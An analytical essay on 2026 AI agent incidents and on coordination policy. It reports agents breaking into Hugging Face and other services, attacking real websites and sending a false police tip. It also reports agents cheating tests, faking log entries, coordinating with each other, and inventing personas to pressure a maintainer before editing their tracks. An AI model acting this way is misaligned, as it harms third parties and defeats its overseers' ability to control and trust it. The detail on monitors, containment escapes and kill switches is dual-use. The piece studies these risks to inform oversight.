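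Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened next. Two of them work for METR and one for Redwood Research, and they spent six days at OpenAI. About 95% of the agents involved ran an unreleased research model, and the rest ran the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many of the agents had a task that was impossible to complete as instructed. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets cannot be exploited in the intended way. One agent with such a task found that it could leave messages where other agents would see them, and asked for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

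They soon divided the work. An agent with a large remaining budget became the main coordinator and handed out hundreds of assignments, which other agents split up and passed on. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to try experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but might teach the group something.

Trying to cheat on the test, the agents worked out within hours how to produce the right answers. But they mistakenly believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify any answer they had not reached in the intended way. OpenAI wasn't using a scorer of that kind, so they could have got full marks by handing the answers in. Instead they spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer they expected. On 11 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems, hoping to find records that would show how it worked.

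Of the 533 agents active on the message board at that stage, more than 90% quickly joined the attack, and about 700 took part in all. They recognised that it was unethical and outside their task, but thought the research would be useful and were generally inclined to help their "peers". At least one refused, and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* quotes its reasoning, which called the activity malicious. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the agents also got into four other services, which OpenAI has not named.

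OpenAI had an earlier warning. Agents had been using unapproved message boards in training since May, and on 26 June some gained full control of an internal service. The agents' heavy use crashed that service on 4 July, and OpenAI opened a security investigation the next day. It paused some tests, replaced the service with a clean copy and approved a restart on 7 July. Within about 20 hours of the first new runs, agents were communicating again.

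The attack lasted about two days. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process killed them, but do not identify it. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, but agents still had access to parts of OpenAI's infrastructure after that.

The investigators relied heavily on Sol to read the records, which ran to many millions of tokens for a typical agent. Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. About 7% of the records contained entries that agents had faked, though the fakes the investigators found were all small and obvious.

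### Tests that reached real people

Anthropic's models also attacked real systems during tests. Anthropic had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but the test environment was online because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner (Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026)). Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs, and an internal research model attacked other organisations' systems. Anthropic found these cases by searching old records. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* emphasises that no model had decided to break out.

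According to that account, Claude attacked real targets because it had false information. But when Anthropic tested this by editing a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Mythos 5 still attacked, while acknowledging a greater chance of real harm. In Claude's favour, each incident involved a single copy that kept to the exercise it had been given. None of the copies tried to hide what they had done, and some tried to stop the task.

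Anthropic described a wider set of cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). During tests and staff use, Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. Usually it met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, and Anthropic called the overall impact minimal. But the company took two months to detect and report the tip, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026).

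The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had an incident in the same month while testing seven models on simulated networks. It had deliberately given them access to the open internet, as a human attacker would have, and had switched off the developers' cyber filters. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents went beyond their task in 10 of 122 runs, taking 19 separate actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of these and Sol took two.

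In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people and used them to pressure one of the project's maintainers to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. Another agent posted public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind.

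This behaviour began on 25 July and went unnoticed for up to three days. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and staff ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour. AISI found no real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on an alert person.

### What developers changed

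Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from doing research that let them run code or use internet-connected tools, then allowed the work to resume case by case. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and was still holding back its largest planned run.

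OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which had concentrated on staff use and major training runs and had not covered every run in which a model could use tools. The wider system uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. If it detects a likely breach of a critical boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

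On 20 September, an agent in training that should have been offline gained limited internet access and sent a question to an outside chatbot. The new monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job kept running for two and a half hours, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. If this alert was of the most serious kind, staff far exceeded their 30-minute limit. OpenAI then paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October, while it investigated and blocked the route in two independent places.

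OpenAI now trains its frontier models without a live internet connection and has its strongest models attack the containment to find weaknesses. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that they have found several, including escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. This training setup is close to the secure hardware in Ngo's example of constrained deployment, at least while a model is in training.

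A system called Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It acts on the computers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into an experiment. There is a delay because those computers briefly store their permission to continue, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate that delay. If Control Room breaks down, frontier models in research also stop.

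OpenAI also shelved a model because of how it behaved. GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so the decision seems to have delayed OpenAI by only weeks. It still shows that a company under heavy competitive pressure will sometimes refuse to sell a finished model.

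Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a detector that watches for a model trying to escape a test or unexpectedly getting online. The detector blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its work around 1 October. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published by AISI, says the institute had tightened control of internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run and reconsidered how it designs them. AISI had earlier said it would no longer give agents internet access by default and would check that tasks could be solved in the intended way. Checking the tasks matters because the agents at OpenAI and some of those at AISI had started looking for forbidden routes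 when they thought there was no permitted one.

### A better score, not lasting power

None of these agents is known to have tried to gain lasting power. Most were interested in other people's systems only to finish a task or get a better score. The main coordinator in July hoped Hugging Face's computers were connected to the test, and it seemed to lose interest in the attack when other agents found no connection.

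The attack was nevertheless a small example of why an AI might seek power without wanting it for its own sake. Access to more computers and accounts looked useful for passing a test, so the agents took it. Under Bales's distinction, they sought the power to do things, but they got it at the expense of Hugging Face. An agent whose goal would take years to achieve would have reason to keep and protect such access.

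The July attack is also evidence about cooperation. Ngo's argument allows that misaligned AGIs might fail to take control because they couldn't work together. The agents in the attack started with no plan to cooperate, but within three days hundreds of them were running a joint operation. They duplicated work, quarrelled and impersonated one another, until they devised a way to sign their messages. They weren't independent, since nearly all were copies of one model, and OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in some situations. But an AI takeover would probably involve copies too, and they would probably be just as willing to join.

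### Failing limits or ordinary security failures

Some people see the incidents of 2026 as proof that limits stop working as AI becomes more capable. OpenAI provides good evidence for this view, reporting that earlier models stopped at the edge of their test environment, while a newer, more persistent model kept trying and found weaknesses. AISI had similarly discovered that it judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not reconsider soon enough. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one we will get.

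Running more agents makes this worse. If only one agent in 10,000 would find a particular gap and 30,000 agents look independently, there is about a 95% chance that at least one finds it. In July, the agents that found something told the rest. Developers also have reasons to run large groups. OpenAI, for example, had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the motion of fluids.

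Others see ordinary security failures with ordinary remedies. Anthropic's test was connected to the internet by mistake and AISI's deliberately. OpenAI gave supposedly isolated agents a shared service, set many of them impossible tasks and restarted within days of a serious breach. On this view, these incidents don't show that containment itself has stopped working. Anthropic also searched recent tests it had run inside its own containment software and found no case of a model breaking through to outside systems it wasn't supposed to reach. Models had exploited several faulty settings, but without compromising anything outside. AISI's main advice to other organisations is to get the basics of cyber security right.

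The second view explains better how each incident happened, and the remedies seem to help. OpenAI noticed the September breach within minutes, whereas it had noticed the June one when a service crashed. But the September breach came a month after the company had announced stronger isolation, and UK AISI says that AI progress has outpaced several of the practices for overseeing it. Even careful engineers will always leave some faulty settings, and persistent models are getting better at finding them. Ordinary security can keep up only if it improves about as fast as the models do, which is another reason the speed of development matters. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. That would help security improve faster if the defending models are on the company's side, but Sol's part in the July attack makes that hard to assume.

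Ordinary security measures such as isolation also protect OpenAI much less once a model is deployed. A model in training can work offline, but one that helps OpenAI's staff has access to the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages. OpenAI says that nobody can yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm, so most of the protection has to come from filters and monitoring. Monitoring is becoming harder as models reveal less in their written reasoning.

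### "Just switch it off"

A common objection to the whole argument is that people can always switch off a dangerous AI. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) quotes President Trump's simple version: "We'll have a little gear. Boom." In July, some members of Congress proposed an AI Kill Switch Act to give federal authorities such a power, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026).

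The events of 2026 partly support the objection. The agents ran on computers that other people controlled, and they stopped when someone or something ended their runs or cut off their access. They don't seem to have resisted. When Hugging Face locked the agents out, one of them assumed the service was overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover.

But someone has to notice the danger before they can switch anything off. In September, the 35-second halt would have made little difference by itself, because nearly all of the two and a half hours passed before anyone stopped the job. In July, a message board went from nothing to more than a thousand messages in about two and a half hours. This is why OpenAI wants severe cases to trigger an automatic shutdown. That would sometimes stop harmless work, and it would still depend on a monitor that recognised the danger.

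A capable AI might also try to prevent the shutdown, since it can't finish its task once it is off. The agents in July did not behave like that. Some crashed their own runs to get information for the group, and the agent that started the message board gave its notes to a copy with a larger budget. This is reassuring about self-preservation, but it also means that switching off one agent would not have ended the project. A good safeguard is a central switch that stops all the agents at once and also stops them if the switch itself fails, so that an AI can't keep running by breaking it.

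A shutdown switch in a developer's data centre cannot stop copies of a model running elsewhere, so OpenAI's new precautions are most useful early, while every copy is still on OpenAI's hardware.

People must also be willing to use the off switch. OpenAI says that securing its research after July brought great cost and delay, even though the models were still in the laboratory. Once an economy depended on an AI, switching it off would cause immediate and certain harm, while people might still dispute the danger of leaving it on. The objection that people could switch an AI off is therefore much stronger against a sudden attack by a system in a laboratory than against a gradual takeover.

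## Coordination among companies

A company that holds back a dangerous model bears the whole loss, while everyone shares the benefit, including the rivals who take its customers. Ngo's fourth condition, coordination, is about overcoming this problem. Here it means that competitors jointly give something up to lower a risk they share. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra was not coordination, because OpenAI acted alone. Companies also aren't coordinating when each fixes a security flaw that would have cost it money anyway.

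### Ngo's pessimism and two replies

In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo advised against relying on much coordination. Countries and companies have not done enough about global warming, even though it is well documented and gets worse gradually. With AGI, they would have to act on a danger that is much harder to predict from how present systems behave. As long as nobody knows how to make AI safe, companies can make money in the short term by ignoring the lack of safety guarantees. Ngo also expected agreement to get harder with each additional company or government at the frontier of AI development.

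In his 2020 comments on Ngo's draft, Ben Garfinkel objected that states and firms are often wary of new technology, giving self-driving cars and military drones as examples. Carmakers have had good commercial reasons to be wary. General Motors stopped funding its Cruise robotaxis in December 2024, about fourteen months after one of them dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. Such an accident has an obvious victim and culprit, and it soon harms the company's business. But a misaligned AI that behaves well for years gives its maker no such commercial reason to be wary. Garfinkel's examples are therefore better evidence that firms will be careful with unreliable AI than that they will be careful with reliable AI that has the wrong goals. Wariness can also fade under pressure, as it did with drones once Russia and Ukraine were using them against each other in large numbers.

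Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argues more broadly that people can hold back even very valuable technologies. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium was killing about 500,000 people a year. Countries with very different cultures have barely pursued human cloning or the genetic modification of babies, without any explicit agreement. Progress can also be slow when nobody is resisting it. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

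Grace also thinks people picture coordination too narrowly, as a world treaty that every party is tempted to break. Almost nobody eats sand, because people know it would be bad for them, and if building AGI were as dangerous to the builder as some people believe, good information might likewise be enough to stop most of it. Coordination, as defined here, would then be unnecessary, because nobody would be giving anything up. Social disapproval could deter some of those who still wanted to build AGI, and countries with similar interests might pass similar laws independently.

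Many of Grace's examples are technologies that had not yet made anyone rich, whereas AI was already earning its leading developers a lot of money by 2026. Nuclear power is a better precedent, because it was already a large industry when many countries slowed it down. But the slowdown came mostly from governments and voters, not from competing power companies.

### A race between two companies

A simple model shows when competitors would choose to be careful. Suppose two companies compete for a prize worth 10. A company that works fast always beats a careful one and takes the whole prize, while two companies working at the same pace get 5 each. The chance of a disaster is 5% if both are careful and 30% if either is fast. A disaster destroys the prize and causes each company a further loss of D.

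| First company | Second company | First company's expected payoff | If D = 5 | If D = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| careful | careful | 4.75 − 0.05D | 4.5 | 3.75 |
| fast | careful | 7 − 0.3D | 5.5 | 1 |
| careful | fast | −0.3D | −1.5 | −6 |
| fast | fast | 3.5 − 0.3D | 2 | −2.5 |

If the second company goes fast, the first always gains 3.5 by going fast too, because a careful company would lose the race and still face the same danger. If the second company is careful, the first gains by going fast only when D is below 9.

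So when D is below 9, each company does better by going fast, whatever the other does. Both would be better off if both were careful, but each gains by breaking a promise to be careful. At D = 5, each gets 2 when both go fast, instead of the 4.5 each would get if both were careful. When D is above 9, each prefers to be careful if the other is, so they mainly need confidence in each other. A company should then be careful if the chance that its rival is careful exceeds 14/(D + 5). This threshold is 56% at D = 20 and about 25% at D = 50.

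Beliefs about the danger therefore change the payoffs each company expects. A company that thinks fast work carries a 10% risk, instead of 30%, will prefer to be careful only if D is above 85. If D is lower, one such company is enough to spoil an agreement, because it will go fast, and its more worried rival then does better by going fast too.

The threshold also rises with the prize, because it is always nine-tenths of the prize's value. A company can't lose more money than it is worth, and the prize for winning this race might be much larger than that. Concern for profit alone is therefore unlikely to make companies careful. Their leaders would have to consider the harm to themselves and everyone else, or the law would have to make companies pay for more of that harm.

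This model is too gloomy in one respect, since it assumes that careful work achieves nothing if the rival is fast. Grace built a model in which one side's safety research also helps the other, at half its value. In one example, the rival puts everything into speed, and unaligned AGI has a 7% chance of causing doom and another 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The other player's best choice is still to put everything into safety, even though it then has no chance of winning, because its research gets the rival halfway to full safety. Grace doesn't put much trust in the numbers, but the example does show that a reckless rival is not always a good reason to race.

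In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied a race among any number of teams, each of which can give up some safety to go faster. They found that adding teams can increase the danger, as Ngo supposed, and so can hostility between teams. More surprisingly, the danger also increases when teams know more about their own and each other's progress. A team that knows a rival is just behind has more reason to cut precautions than a team that doesn't know where it stands, because it has more reason to think a small cut would decide the race.

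This makes it harder to design an agreement, because companies have to share some information with each other. A company can more safely be careful if it sees that a rival is taking precautions, but it could rush its own development if it learns that the rival is catching up.

### Promises that each company could change

The leading developers began publishing safety frameworks in 2023. Each company described the dangerous abilities it would test for and the safeguards it would need before going further. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Each company made its promises to the public separately and could rewrite them on its own.

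Two of them later made more allowance for competition. OpenAI's April 2025 revision let the company adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate, according to TIME's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. In the two-company model, when D is above 9, the sensible policy is to be careful only while the other company is, so such a condition need not be a sign of bad faith. But it lets one reckless company release all the others from their promises. OpenAI tightened its safeguards in response to the attacks of summer 2026, and it now reviews a model before staff can use it and again before release.

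On 29 September, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence" with President Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the companies accepted four layers of oversight, and the White House was considering making them binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Unlike the frameworks, the accord was a joint commitment, but the companies did not agree to slow down.

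Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has more confidence in imitation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that a responsible practice is possible and its rivals copy it to avoid looking worse. He asks people who join Anthropic because of some practice to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done so, he says, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice.

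In the two-company model, this amounts to a reward for being careful. A reward worth 1 would lower the threshold for D from 9 to 5, so even a modest one could matter. It probably works best for practices that outsiders can see and that require little sacrifice, such as publishing a risk report. Giving up a lead is a far larger sacrifice. Amodei acknowledges that a company has more influence over its rivals when it is ahead, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

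### The call to slow down together

By September 2026, leading figures at both companies were saying that setting an example was not enough. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an industry slowdown. On the same day, OpenAI reported that its agents did 3.1 days of work for every day a person worked, according to Constantin (2026), *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*.

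About a week later, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. One reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was that a group of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could have done catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

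This is close to what Ngo hoped for in 2020, when he wrote that agreement would be easier if weaker systems misbehaved in ways that would clearly be catastrophic in stronger ones. The attack made it much easier to extrapolate to stronger systems, at least for Amodei. He says a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time couldn't deceive people or act on their own well enough to be worth studying for those dangers. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

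Amodei proposed three steps, which companies need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's proposed slowdown. Karpf agrees that commercial incentives are driving a race to the bottom, but doubts that the industry should regulate itself. He notes that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, while telling investors of a potential market worth $30 trillion. A slowdown could preserve the leader's position, and Amodei presents it as a way to gain time without giving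 up commercial advantage. This is a good reason to let someone else set the rules, but not much of a reason to think a slowdown would be unsafe. The support from two of Anthropic's rivals also suggests that they didn't see the plan as simply a trick to keep them behind.

### Assessors inside the companies

Amodei's plan starts with outside evaluators because companies can't rely on an agreement that nobody can check. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else. In October, it gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators*. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

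In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Two rivals therefore accepted a similar burden within about a month of each other, which is the closest companies have come to real coordination so far.

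Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking some of the things assessors could check: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee agents' actions, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several organisations monitor these figures. If two companies reported the same measures and outsiders confirmed them, each company would have much better grounds for believing that the other was keeping a promise.

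But some of these measures also reveal how far ahead a company is, and *Racing to the Precipice* suggests that it is better for rivals to learn about precautions than about progress. Anthropic's redactions to METR's autumn assessment had a similar effect, though METR could still disclose whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. Another solution is for the same assessors to work inside several companies and see everything, but tell each company only whether the others are complying. METR already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, but each company decides how much access to give and could presumably end the arrangement.

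### Limits on capability

The second step is harder because companies would have to agree on what to limit. In October, Altman described to OpenAI's staff three proposals that the industry had discussed, according to The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem*. The article predicted that OpenAI would find agreement difficult.

In November, Pachocki suggested that the industry use perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability p to the token that actually comes next. The loss is the average of −ln p, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens, so a lower perplexity means the model predicts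 text better.

Companies would adopt a shared series of limits based on loss and other measurements. Each would commit not to cross the next limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. Pachocki also published OpenAI's loss figures going back to GPT-3.5, information that companies rarely share.

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI to keep getting smarter, but with limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that companies would have to show adequate safeguards before each increase in capability. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

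Anthropic's chief science officer replied four days later. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal, offered to work on shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss curve. He accepts that loss is an excellent research tool, which can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. As the basis for a limit, he thinks it has three drawbacks:

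- It misses much of what makes a model capable, because it doesn't measure what the model learns from reinforcement learning later in training.
- Companies could easily game it.
- It would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which the limit doesn't cover.

The last drawback looks the most serious. Jeffrey Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that reinforcement learning can make models better at controlling what their written reasoning shows. Limiting only loss might therefore encourage training that makes models harder to monitor, even though the agreement would depend on monitoring them well. Pachocki's proposal allows other measurements, which would help, but each one would give companies something else to argue about.

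In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose limiting the computing power companies use to make AI more capable, which would avoid having to measure intelligence. The simplest rule would count everything a company does, but then a company that reached its limit couldn't use its remaining computers for safety research or to serve customers. They therefore exempt some of this work and try to write a definition that still works when companies relabel their projects. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up AI. They also exclude anything that uses little computing power, which would be a serious gap if AI researchers could make important discoveries mostly by thinking. Whether they could is still an open question.

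All these proposals also need a test for when companies may go further. Developers can measure loss and computing power fairly precisely, but they have no comparable measure of how well they understand a model. A company that wanted to cross a limit could point to its latest monitoring results, and its rivals would have to decide whether to believe them or cross the limit too.

Competition law may be another obstacle, because authorities often treat agreements between rivals to hold back a product as illegal. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination would need government support. Pachocki's version, in which each company adopts the limits individually, might be easier to defend legally, but it would also leave each company free to drop them.

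### A trillion-dollar reason to keep going

Anthropic raised about $81 billion when it went public on 19 November, and was worth roughly $1.75 trillion by the end of that day, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026). Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026) reports that the company had also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about thirteen years of revenue at that rate. Anthropic has to grow very quickly to meet them, but its growth slowed in the third quarter.

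A joint slowdown would cost each company less than slowing down alone, because customers would have no better product to switch to. But the companies would still have to pay for their data centres, and it would take them longer to earn the money. The shareholders bought their shares after Amodei had publicly called for slower progress, so presumably they either doubted that it would happen or didn't expect it to cost them much.

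Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission, and that it would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. He also considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, without really arguing for it. That belief matters in the two-company model because a company that thinks it can build AI safely has much less reason to hold back.

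A company can say "we would slow down if the others did" without giving anything up, so it might say this whether or not it meant to comply. Accepting a loss as part of an agreement would be better evidence of its sincerity. OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026, but it did so alone and in response to its own failures. By 4 December, OpenAI and Anthropic had exchanged loss curves and offered to work together, but had not announced a limit that bound them both. In October, the month after Amodei called for slower progress, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

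## Coordination among governments

Companies that agree to slow down have little power to punish one that cheats. A government can fine the cheat or shut down its data centres, and it can change competition law to make the agreement legal. But its power covers only the companies within its reach, so if it restrains its own developers, it has to consider what foreign ones will do. States are therefore in much the same position as the two companies in the race example, because no court above them can enforce a bargain.

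### What states would have to agree on

An agreement that made a takeover less likely would need a threshold, a system of inspection and a power to halt development.

The threshold determines which AI systems the agreement covers. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Officials can apply this test before a model exists, because developers plan their computing budgets in advance. But the threshold becomes outdated as training methods improve. If they become three times as efficient each year, a developer could match a model trained with 10^25 operations two years later with a ninth of the computing power, and so stay under the limit. A threshold based on ability, such as doing AI research without human help, would correspond more closely to the danger. Someone would have to build the model before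 testing it, though, and a model that recognised the test might deliberately do badly.

Inspection of AI models would have to start before their release. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran an unreleased model, so a treaty limited to released models would not have covered them.

States would probably find the power to halt training runs hardest to accept. An official might have to stop a run that had cost billions of dollars, on evidence the developer disputed. Each state would also have to believe that the other would halt its own leading company's runs.

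### How states could check on each other

Advanced AI needs chips that are hard to make and, in large numbers, hard to hide. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and a few factories, mainly in Taiwan, use them to make nearly all the best AI chips. Governments could register each chip as it leaves the factory. China makes its own AI chips with older equipment, so it would have to let inspectors into those factories too.

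A registered chip could also prove roughly where it is by answering a coded message with a signature that no other chip can produce. Light travels 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so a chip that answers within that time can't be more than 150 kilometres from the sender.

The larger a training run is, the harder it is to hide. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. To reach the EU's threshold in 100 days, a developer needs about 2,900 H100s. They would fit in a warehouse and use about 4 megawatts, including cooling. A run a hundred times larger needs about 290,000 chips and 400 megawatts, roughly what 300,000 American homes use. Satellites can easily spot a site that size by its power lines and cooling equipment.

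Satellites can't show what a data centre is computing. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are working on. Developers would keep records of their training runs, and inspectors would check that the recorded runs could have produced the snapshots. Inspectors would only need to check a sample of chips. If a secret run used 1% of a country's registered chips, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

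This works only for chips on the register. In early December, members of Congress questioned Jensen Huang, the former head of Nvidia, about chips that had allegedly reached China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang said he had been unaware of any diversion, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged his earlier statement that he had "counted every one" of the chips shipped to Megaspeed. Foreign inspectors would have much less access to shipping records than the manufacturer does.

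Reinforcement learning is also hard to distinguish from serving customers when seen from outside, because both consist largely of a model writing answers and taking actions. Inspectors who looked closely enough to tell the difference might also see trade secrets or military work. Counting chips would not reveal a new method that let a small cluster do the work of a large one.

The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, which had no inspections, and secretly built up an enormous programme to make them. With present methods, states could probably detect a very large AI training project, but they couldn't be confident of detecting a small one.

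### Which rules bind anyone

International summits have produced promises that nobody can enforce. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration recognising that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks. At the Paris summit in February 2025, however, Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry (Abiri, 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*), and neither the United States nor Britain signed the final statement. The summits' most useful result may be the government institutes that now test models, beginning with Britain's, although they depend largely on companies' cooperation.

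The EU's AI Act binds companies. Its duties for makers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, though models already on sale by then have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to have a dangerous model withdrawn from the European market. The delays that the Commission proposed in November 2025 affect a different part of the Act, which covers high-risk uses of AI such as hiring. The Act has much less power over a model that an American company keeps for its own staff, because the Commission can block the company's sales in Europe but can't stop it from training a model in the United States.

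The United States, which has the leading developers, has no federal law of this kind. By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Three proposals under consideration in December would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, according to Hashim and colleagues.

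| Proposal | Who tests the models | Main requirement | Party support |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | independent organisations | evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards | Democrats |
| MONITOR Act | independent organisations | government approval before release | Democrats |
| SAFE AI Act | government evaluators inside companies | binding standards, with tests before internal or public use | Democrats and one Republican |

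FRONTIER began in July as a bipartisan bill. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the original would have set uniform national standards to avoid rules that differ by state. The revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, and Jay Obernolte, the bill's former sponsor and a Republican, has not formally backed it.

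The SAFE AI Act would do the most to reduce takeover risk, because it covers internal deployment and the speed of development. The regulator could require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the inputs to their development. It could also require a given level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

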